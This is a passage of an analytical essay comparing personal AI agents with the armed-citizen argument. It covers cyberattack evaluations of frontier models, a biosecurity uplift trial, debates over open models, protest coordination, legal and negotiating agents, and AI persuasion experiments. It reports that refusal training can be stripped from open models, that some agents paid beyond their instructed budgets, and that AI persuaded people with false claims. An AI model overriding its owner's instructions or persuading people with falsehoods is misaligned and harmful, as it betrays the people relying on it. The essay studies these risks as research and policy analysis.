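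Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. A worked example shows why such a small share matters. The inputs are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. Suppose exactly one in a million of the world's 8.3 billion people attempts mass harm with an agent. That makes 8,300 attempts:

| Attempts prevented | Expected successes | Deaths if each success kills 16 | Deaths if each kills a million |
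|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83 | about 1,300 | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 0.83 | about 13 | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 0.0083 | fewer than one | 8,300 |

For rifles, the relevant column is 16 deaths per success, the number killed at Erfurt. Preventing 99 percent of attempts would then leave about 1,300 deaths, which is terrible but small beside the roughly 400,000 murders in the world each year. If each success kills a million people, preventing 99 percent would still be catastrophic, and even 99.99 percent leaves about a 56 percent chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Under step 4 of the armed-citizen argument, people can live with some holders' misuse. Whether they can depends far more on how many people each success kills than on how many holders are wicked.

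Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of such people would help much. He estimates that halving it might lower the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 percent, because for many possible weapons, half as many attackers would still be plenty.

The example may be too gloomy. In it, everyone who wants to do mass harm is able to try, but many such people are disorganised, give up or tell somebody. Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Whether AI agents have brought anyone closer to the worst column is partly an empirical question, and the evidence differs between hacking and biology.

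### What agents can do in hacking

AISI tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do them all. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73 percent of AISI's shorter expert-level hacking tasks. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

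AISI reported in May that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes the doubling of Mythos Preview's success rate, which came without a new model release. With only ten attempts each time, part of the improvement could be luck.

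The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that "The Last Ones" had no active defences, meaning nobody was watching the network or trying to throw the intruder out. That was a good reason for doubt in May, but a weaker one by autumn, when Astra took over AISI's defended network.

The same article reports AISI's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. A good personal agent needs both abilities, so a supplier can't easily build one that is excellent at running a business but bad at hacking. The supplier can train the agent to refuse to hack, though *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that other people can undo this training in an open model.

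Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a fair reply from some sceptics, who note that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This suggests that skill in simulations is far from enough to cause a real disaster. The launch is weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone had such a model without restrictions, because OpenAI's filters were in place and few people want a catastrophe, but the example of one person in a million is about those few.

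Anthropic responded to Mythos Preview by starting a project worth more than $100 million to repair the world's most critical software. Such a project protects that software only if the repairs are finished before attackers get a similar model. Open models seem to trail the best closed ones by about four months in general. If the same gap holds for hacking, defenders have about that long. Many victims of WannaCry hadn't installed a free patch that had been available for two months.

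### What agents can do in biology

The best direct evidence in biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled producing a virus. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance.

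This result counts against the fear that a chatbot turns a beginner into a virologist. Laboratory work depends on manual skill, patience and noticing when something has gone wrong, which are hard to learn from written instructions. But only about nine people in the two groups finished, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. The models were more than a year old by late 2026, a long time in this field. The trial also tested beginners, and a trained biologist who wanted to do harm might gain more from an agent, or might hardly need one.

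Other sources are more pessimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that AI built for defence can speed up attacks, because attack and defence rely on much of the same knowledge. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

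AI is already very good at hacking, but in theory defenders have a reasonable hope of winning in the end by repairing every software flaw. There is little proof that AI helps beginners much in biology, but if it ever does, defenders may have no equivalent to those repairs.

### Would everyone be safer with the same tools?

Zuckerberg uses hacking as his example in his essay for Meta. If only one person had a superintelligence for computer security, he writes, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, all systems would become safer than they are today because it would find and repair their weaknesses. He points out that widely used open-source software has become more secure because more people look for its faults. In the long run, he expects AI to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", meaning that someone can prove the code does only what it should.

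Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives this some support. Zuckerberg's secure world is the bottom row of their table, where defenders have found every vulnerability. But he compares one armed person with a world in which everyone has finished arming and repairing, and leaves out the rows between. Proving that code is correct also doesn't stop an employee from giving his password to a convincing caller.

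Ordinary people can help with defence. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old researcher in Devon, halted WannaCry by registering a web address that the program checked before it spread. If more people had capable agents, there would be more chances for this kind of help, but there would also be more attacks like WannaCry, and hospitals would still have to install their software updates.

In his reply to Zuckerberg's July 2026 op-ed, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, Wroe focuses on the transition that the op-ed leaves out. He argues that even if a stable balance exists, the world might first go through a period of "cyber and other security carnage" bad enough to prevent the good future that Zuckerberg expects. He also thinks the comparison with open-source software misses the point. Millions of users can find accidental bugs in a program, but security experts worry that people will remove an open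 model's safeguards and deliberately misuse it. He likens Zuckerberg's plan to copying the brains of the last generation's best hackers and hoping that the copies will have better intentions.

In *Running amok*, Wroe and Bassi argue that a rapid flood of weapons favours attackers. They want governments to act as sheriff, as Barack Obama suggested for the internet in 2015, but with the leading AI companies beside them. Wroe's own remedy is to release capabilities cautiously, so that defenders can keep pace at each step, and to negotiate restraint with China.

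Wroe is less convincing about guns. He says gun death statistics refute the idea that more guns make people safer, but he cites none, and the effect of gun ownership on crime is a separate dispute. His argument about AI doesn't depend on this claim. He and Zuckerberg both want AI to be widely available eventually, and both want critical systems repaired first. They disagree mainly about whether the public should wait while those repairs are made.

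Wroe also argues that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his strategy, and that a strategy that needs an exemption for the most dangerous case can't be very reliable for the others. The longer August essay treats biology differently from hacking, but it doesn't propose withholding capable models from the public. It asks AI companies to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve new medicines faster. Zuckerberg observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because it isn't profitable. He would adjust if harmful cases appeared. Adjusting after the harm is a sensible response to a case like Erfurt, but a poor one if the first case kills a million people.

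### The case for a single authority

Some people conclude that nobody should have such weapons except a central authority. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post by someone who works on limiting the spread of dangerous AI, builds the case in steps:

1. Advanced AI may make it possible to design cheap weapons that destroy on a vast scale, and the cost of training such AI keeps falling.
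2. Defenders must prepare for every such weapon, while an attacker needs only one that they have neglected. He could release two pandemics at once for much less than it costs to prepare for two.
3. Threats of retaliation work between a few states but break down as more actors get the weapons.
4. Somebody must therefore stop the weapons from spreading before they become cheap, and can do so only from a position of greater strength.

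The author expects the United States and China to take this role and thinks the public could still use AI once the authority had removed the dangerous abilities from it. He adds that most people might live well even if a handful of leaders held all the power, because AI would make a comfortable life so cheap that a few generous ones could pay for everyone to have it.

The argument holds if there is even one such weapon that nobody can defend against, which is Bostrom's black ball. Bostrom's remedy is surveillance thorough enough to catch anyone who starts preparing mass destruction. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's output.

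Bostrom offers no verdict on whether the world should build it, and admits that such powers could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. That is a serious problem for the armed-citizen argument. If misuse of agents is as dangerous as he fears, the solution to step 4 removes what steps 1 to 3 were meant to provide, because a population under constant watch can't organise against its ruler, whatever agents it owns.

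Governments usually have a middle option, which is to control dangerous materials. Countries that let people own rifles still license explosives. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA, so that nobody needs a private machine for making it, and Zuckerberg would also rather control physical materials than knowledge. An authority that controls a short list of ingredients needs much less power than one that approves every AI model. But this approach works only for weapons that need rare ingredients, so it can't prevent attacks with malicious software.

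### Stronger than any citizen, weaker than all of them

Zuckerberg wants a state that can always defeat criminals and citizens who can still check that state. These aims are compatible if the state is stronger than any gang but weaker than the people as a whole. Madison's figures meet this condition by a wide margin, since 30,000 soldiers could defeat any band of robbers but not half a million militiamen.

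Agents leave less room for a state that is stronger than any one citizen but weaker than all of them together. If the state can buy more compute than its citizens, it may be stronger than all of them combined. And if one person with an agent can do enormous harm in secret, the state has to find him before its greater strength can protect anyone. A police force that discovers 99.99 percent of secret plots to spread a disease could also easily discover who is planning a strike.

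This problem arises in the essay's approach to privacy. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems, but Meta can't report what his private mode hides from it. Meta could switch off dangerous abilities in that mode, or have the agent refuse and tell nobody, but he doesn't say which he would choose. Both options would protect privacy better than letting people watch, but neither would stop someone who runs an altered open model at home.

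His plan works best where defence means repairing things. An engineer can make a hospital's software safer from every attacker without reading anyone's private messages. Clean air in buildings and fast vaccine production would protect people from disease in a similar way. The state could spend heavily on all of these without gaining any power over its citizens. Early access to the strongest models is more troubling, because an agency given a model to find and repair flaws can also keep some of them secret for its own use.

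### Reach as leverage

A commenter on the forum post takes the opposite view of dangerous weapons. He argues that peasants became politically important when firearms let them shoot a knight, because until then the powerful could exploit them without risk. He thinks people get rights from their ability to threaten, and that their economic value only makes them worth exploiting. He therefore welcomes cheap weapons that favour attack, so long as a small group can hurt the strongest powers but not defeat them. He cites North Korea, whose rulers can deter the world with nuclear weapons while their subjects have no means of threatening those rulers.

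This account oversimplifies the history, since peasants with guns lived under kings for centuries. But agents would give citizens leverage that rifles never did. A rifle mostly threatens the soldier in front of it, who may be a conscript with no say in the ruler's decisions, while the ruler is protected behind walls. An agent could reach the ruler's bank accounts, his secret files or the trains that move his army, and an exile could send it from another continent.

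Hackers have tried this without advanced agents. In January 2022 a small group called the Belarusian Cyber-Partisans locked computers belonging to the state railway. They demanded freedom for 50 political prisoners and the removal of Russian troops from Belarus, and said they had left the railway's safety systems alone. They caused some disruption and embarrassment, but the government did not give in, and Russian troops crossed from Belarus into Ukraine a month later.

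A few people with strong agents could frighten a government without any popular support, whereas a rebel with a rifle needed thousands of others to share his grievance. Those few might want free elections or a theocracy. Because a ruler can protect himself better than most of his subjects can, an attack on hospitals or the power supply would mainly hurt the people the attackers claimed to be acting for.

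## What can agents do for citizens that arms cannot?

When a government or a company treats people badly, it usually does so through paperwork rather than force. A tax office makes a mistake, an insurer rejects a claim or a landlord keeps a deposit, and the person gives up because fighting it would take more time and money than it is worth. A rifle is no use here, but an agent can read the contract, find the rule and write the appeal. It can also check every contract a town council has awarded against the public register of company directors, which few residents have time to do.

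A rifle restrains a ruler only when people are ready to rebel, so it does little about abuses that nobody would die over, whereas an agent is useful as soon as an official makes a wrong decision. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) suggests that agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people, which would help those on low incomes most because official procedures burden them most. But if offices redesign their services around agents, people without one could end up worse off. People with nobody else to turn to would also suffer most when an agent fails.

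### Why a ruler's opponents stay at home

Agents might also help people resist a ruler together, which is harder than it looks even when nearly everyone hates him. *The paradox of revolution* (Tullock, 1971) explains why. If a revolt brings in a better government, everyone gets it, including those who stayed at home, so someone deciding whether to join has to consider only what her own choice changes.

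Let *d* be the amount by which she raises the revolt's chance of success, *V* what a better government is worth to her, *r* any private reward for taking part, such as a job or the excitement, and *c* the expected cost of punishment and injury. She joins if *dV* + *r* exceeds *c*. If a better government is worth a million dollars to her and she raises the chance of success by only 1 in 100,000, *dV* is 10 dollars. If she faces a 1 percent chance of a prison term she would pay 200,000 dollars to avoid, *c* is 2,000 dollars, so she stays at home, as does everyone else who reasons this way.

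Tullock concluded that private rewards and punishments explain who joins a revolt much better than hopes for the country do. Giving her a rifle barely changes the result. It may raise *d* a little, but it also raises *c*, because soldiers are more likely to shoot at an armed person. The armed-citizen argument is based on how many people own weapons, but what matters to a ruler is how many would risk using them.

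Apolte (2016), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, argues that Tullock overlooked unintended revolutions, which can happen when taking part demands little of each person. But Apolte agrees with Tullock that nobody can infer the likelihood of a successful uprising from how deprived a population is. If so, a quiet country may be badly governed, and a ruler learns less from the size of a revolt than believers in armed citizens tend to assume.

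Another obstacle is that people hide what they think. In a 1989 article, *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran argued that people who oppose a government often pretend to support it, because they can see the penalty for dissent but not how many others secretly agree with them. As with Granovetter's soldiers, each person waits for enough others to move first. A small event can then set off a revolution that surprises even the people in it. In Leipzig, the Monday marches grew from about a thousand people in early September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Of the East Germans polled the next year, 76 percent said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

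### Promises to march

Agents could work on both obstacles:

1. Each person privately tells her agent what she thinks of the government and how much she would risk.
2. The agents add up the answers using encryption that reveals the total but no names. People learn how many others share their opinion.
3. Each person makes a conditional promise, such as "I will march if 50,000 others do". Nobody has to act unless enough people promise.
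4. Once they have, the agents tell everyone the date at the same moment.
5. The agents arrange coaches, childcare and lawyers, so that taking part costs each person less.

In Tullock's terms, this works mainly by lowering *c*. If the police can arrest 500 people in a day, each person's chance of arrest is 50 percent in a crowd of 1,000 and 1 percent in a crowd of 50,000.

Several writers expect agents to make this sort of cooperation easy. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, imagines agents that mobilise, negotiate and verify on people's behalf. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, describes a factory that wants to pollute more. The agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting the extra pollution. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) compares networks of people who let AI help them post coordinated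 political messages to a labour union. A hub can release thousands of messages at once, which makes each participant harder to target than a lone dissident.

Knowing how many others plan to protest may not be enough to bring people out, though. Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, the economist Davide Cantoni and his colleagues told some students how many of their fellow students planned to go. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, presumably because they felt less needed. That march was fairly safe. Where the police shoot or arrest people, safety in numbers should matter more, but people are still tempted to let others take the risk.

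Surveillance could more than undo the gain, because a ruler who obtains the promises has a list of his opponents before they act. In January 2014, people near the protests in Kyiv received a text message saying they had been registered as participants in a mass riot. The sender needed only their phones' locations. An agent may also hold records of why its user went and who persuaded them.

A ruler could also join the scheme by making fake promises. If 10,000 real people have promised to march once 50,000 people have promised, he can add 40,000 fakes and bring the real marchers out on a day when his police are ready. Their chance of arrest is then 5 percent instead of the 1 percent they had accepted. To keep out fakes, the organisers must check that each promise comes from a different living person, which usually means checking government-issued documents. Cryptographers can prove that someone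 is on an official register without revealing who she is, but the ruler can still add invented people to the register.

Agents would probably help most where opposition is legal and the only obstacle is that people are busy or badly organised, as in a block of tenants or a small union, and least where having your name on a list is enough to put you in prison.

### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

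In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg considers a more ordinary kind of conflict, the court case. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage "even if they were wrong on the merits". If everyone had one, he expects courts would be fairer and more efficient.

He is most clearly right about cases in which one side now has no lawyer. In American eviction cases, roughly four in five landlords have a lawyer, but fewer than one in twenty tenants do. A tenant can lose because she missed a deadline or didn't know the law gave her a defence, and a competent agent would prevent both mistakes. Good agents might also keep people out of court. Many trials happen because both sides expect to win, and if their agents predict the same verdict, they can settle for about that amount.

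Equally good lawyers help less when the result depends on how much each side spends. Tullock argued, according to Econlib, that whatever people spend competing for a privilege, such as a tariff, is itself a loss to the economy. In his later model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The table applies that model to a lawsuit between a tenant and a landlord over 10,000 dollars. In an even case, both sides' dollars count equally. In a strong case, each dollar the tenant spends counts as much as nine of the landlord's.

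| Tenant's case | Tenant's budget | Tenant spends | Landlord spends | Tenant's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | No limit | $2,500 | $2,500 | 50% |
| Even | $100 | $100 | $900 | 10% |
| Strong | No limit | $900 | $900 | 90% |
| Strong | $100 | $100 | $2,100 | 30% |

Giving both sides a lawyer ten times as good changes none of these figures, because each side's share of the argument stays the same. The tenant with a strong case and 100 dollars still usually loses, and a larger budget would help her more than a better lawyer. Money matters less in real courts than in this model, because judges don't simply count arguments and a clear case may need only one. Courts can also reduce its advantage by limiting the length of submissions or making the loser pay the winner's costs.

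Cheap lawyers would also bring more cases. Many people who wouldn't spend 1,000 dollars to recover a 200-dollar deposit would spend one dollar. Some of the new claims would be just, and others would be invented in the hope of a quick settlement. If a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 2,000, its backlog grows by 1,000 every year, and the delay favours whoever is holding the disputed money. Zuckerberg's promise of efficiency therefore depends on both courts and lawyers getting faster.

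Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the design of agents as a game in which each person picks the agent that serves him best, and show that the result can be bad for everyone. Their remedy is mediation, which in a housing dispute might mean an agent that both sides trust to propose a settlement before either pays for more argument.

### Agents that bargain for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when agents of different quality negotiate, though over prices and not in court. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee got an agent with 100 dollars to spend, and the agents haggled with one another without consulting anybody. In two of the market's four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of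 getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead, and nobody knew about the difference.

People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus sold it to the same buyer.

The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Unlike a militiaman with a bad musket, who soon finds out, a person with a bad agent may have no reason to complain or switch.

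These were colleagues trading small things in a friendly market, and Anthropic sells the better model, but other researchers have found a similar gap. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models bargain over real products, from electronics to homes, without people. Compared with deals between two copies of a strong model, weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more and weak sellers got 7 to 14 percent less. Two percent of the price of a $300,000 home is $6,000. Some agents also made costly mistakes by disobeying their instructions. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to pay more than its budget in nearly 12 percent of cases, and some buyers revealed their budget and then paid more than the list price.

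But a better model doesn't always earn more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated companies buying from suppliers. As a buyer, the small GPT-4o-mini earned an expected $2,782, while the much more capable GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. The small model made more irrational deals and failed to reach a deal more often, but it still earned more because the capable model tended to split the gains more evenly. Someone who wants an advocate may therefore not want the most reasonable agent.

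An agent's results can also depend on who instructs it. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) compared people who bargained themselves with people who wrote instructions for agents. The agents' results were, if anything, more unequal, and they varied with who had written the instructions. The study calls the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency". In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. This may be because Claude interviewed every participant and turned the answers into instructions, which would have helped the people who are worst at writing them.

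People also like to stay in control, even when delegating would bring better results. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three and could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. The adviser was the choice of 44 percent and the delegate of 19 percent, but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total earnings. With the adviser or coach, people kept changing or ignoring good proposals. Their caution is understandable given how agents behaved in the tests of 2026.

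Sending an agent may put people at a disadvantage. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), proposers labelled as human offered an average of 3.17 points to opponents labelled as human and 2.49 to those labelled as AI, even when the AI was described as acting for a person. An official or landlord who feels no obligation to be fair to software may treat a citizen worse when she sends an agent than when she comes in person.

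*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for unequal agents: a basic service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching by ability could work between someone selling a bicycle and a buyer, but it is less useful to a citizen dealing with the tax office, because she can't choose a different tax office with a weaker agent.

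### When the agent argues against the citizen

An agent that can argue for a tenant can also argue for a ruler. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people in Britain rated a political proposal, such as a tax or health policy, then chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. They weren't told which they were talking to.

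The AI models moved opinions further than every group of people they competed against. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 points on a 100-point scale, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised them by under 7 pence.

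Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage over human debaters. A debater typed about 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI produced nearly 300 almost at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell which conversations contained more false claims.

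When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But a ruler who wants to win a referendum needs the effect to last only until people vote, and a personal agent that talks to its holder every day would have many chances to renew it. The experiments didn't test repeated conversations. They also used paid volunteers who had agreed to chat, whereas most people can ignore a political message.

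Verdon hopes that people's own AI will keep them from being fooled. An agent could check 37 claims as quickly as another agent can make them, which its holder could not do. But the holder would have to trust the agent, which may be the most persuasive speaker in her life. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equally good AI, its suppliers could gain power by choosing which positions it will argue for. They also see a more hopeful possibility, that AI could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer rivals.

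### What an appeal is worth without a judge

An appeal works only if somebody with power has to read it and obey the result. Krier admits that bargaining has the same limit. People who hold political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. The residents' agents can sell the factory owner permission to pollute because a court will make him pay. If the factory belongs to the president's brother, he may pollute without paying.

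Chile under Augusto Pinochet gives some idea of what legal help can achieve in a dictatorship. Between 1973 and 1983, lawyers working for the churches filed about 5,400 petitions asking the courts to protect people whom the regime had detained. The courts accepted about ten. The petitions were close to useless for freeing prisoners, and better lawyers would hardly have changed that, because the judges weren't rejecting them for lack of good arguments.

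The files were still useful because they recorded who had disappeared and when, and a truth commission used them after Pinochet left office in 1990. In October 1988 the regime held a referendum on whether he should stay in power, and the opposition sent people to the polling stations to run its own count. That made fraud harder to hide, and on the night of the vote the head of the air force told reporters that Pinochet seemed to have lost. With agents, this kind of work could take far less labor. They could collect testimony, match it with photographs and add up results from every polling station within minutes. But the opposition also needed the regime to hold a vote and an air force commander to admit the result.

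Where courts and elections still work, agents could do a lot to keep officials within the law, and they might help people notice early when a government starts to weaken those institutions. Where those institutions are gone, an agent can still explain a decree, help someone plan an escape or preserve evidence, but it can't make anyone obey a judgment. Peaceful uses of agents have the least to offer in this situation, which is the one believers in armed citizens care about most.

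### Access and a say

The discussion so far treats citizens as users of agents that others designed. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that being able to use AI isn't enough, and propose a "Right to AI", a right of people and communities to help govern the AI systems that affect them. They borrow the idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that residents should shape their city rather than leave it to planners and markets.

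Mushkani and colleagues rank ways of governing AI on a ladder. On the lowest rung, people are consumers who can use AI and perhaps answer a survey about it. Above that, companies take some advice from users, then governments set the rules, and at the top citizens share control. Zuckerberg's plan to give everyone an agent would mostly sit on the lowest rung, however good the agent was. Mushkani and colleagues want local AI councils, public audits and data that communities manage together. They also warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people and then ignores them.

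Giving holders a share in control would address some weaknesses of personal agents. Holders could vote on what their agents refuse to do, or require the supplier to tell them before it changes a model. This would also bring the scheme closer to Madison's militia, whose officers answered to governments that the militiamen trusted. But a majority could vote to restrict the agents of an unpopular minority, and most people have little time to take part in decisions about software. Public rules are also better than company rules only if the government isn't the threat.

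A council would also need legal powers that somebody enforces. For example, it could have delayed the withdrawal of Fable 5 only if the law had required its consent. A ruler who ignores judges would presumably ignore the council too.
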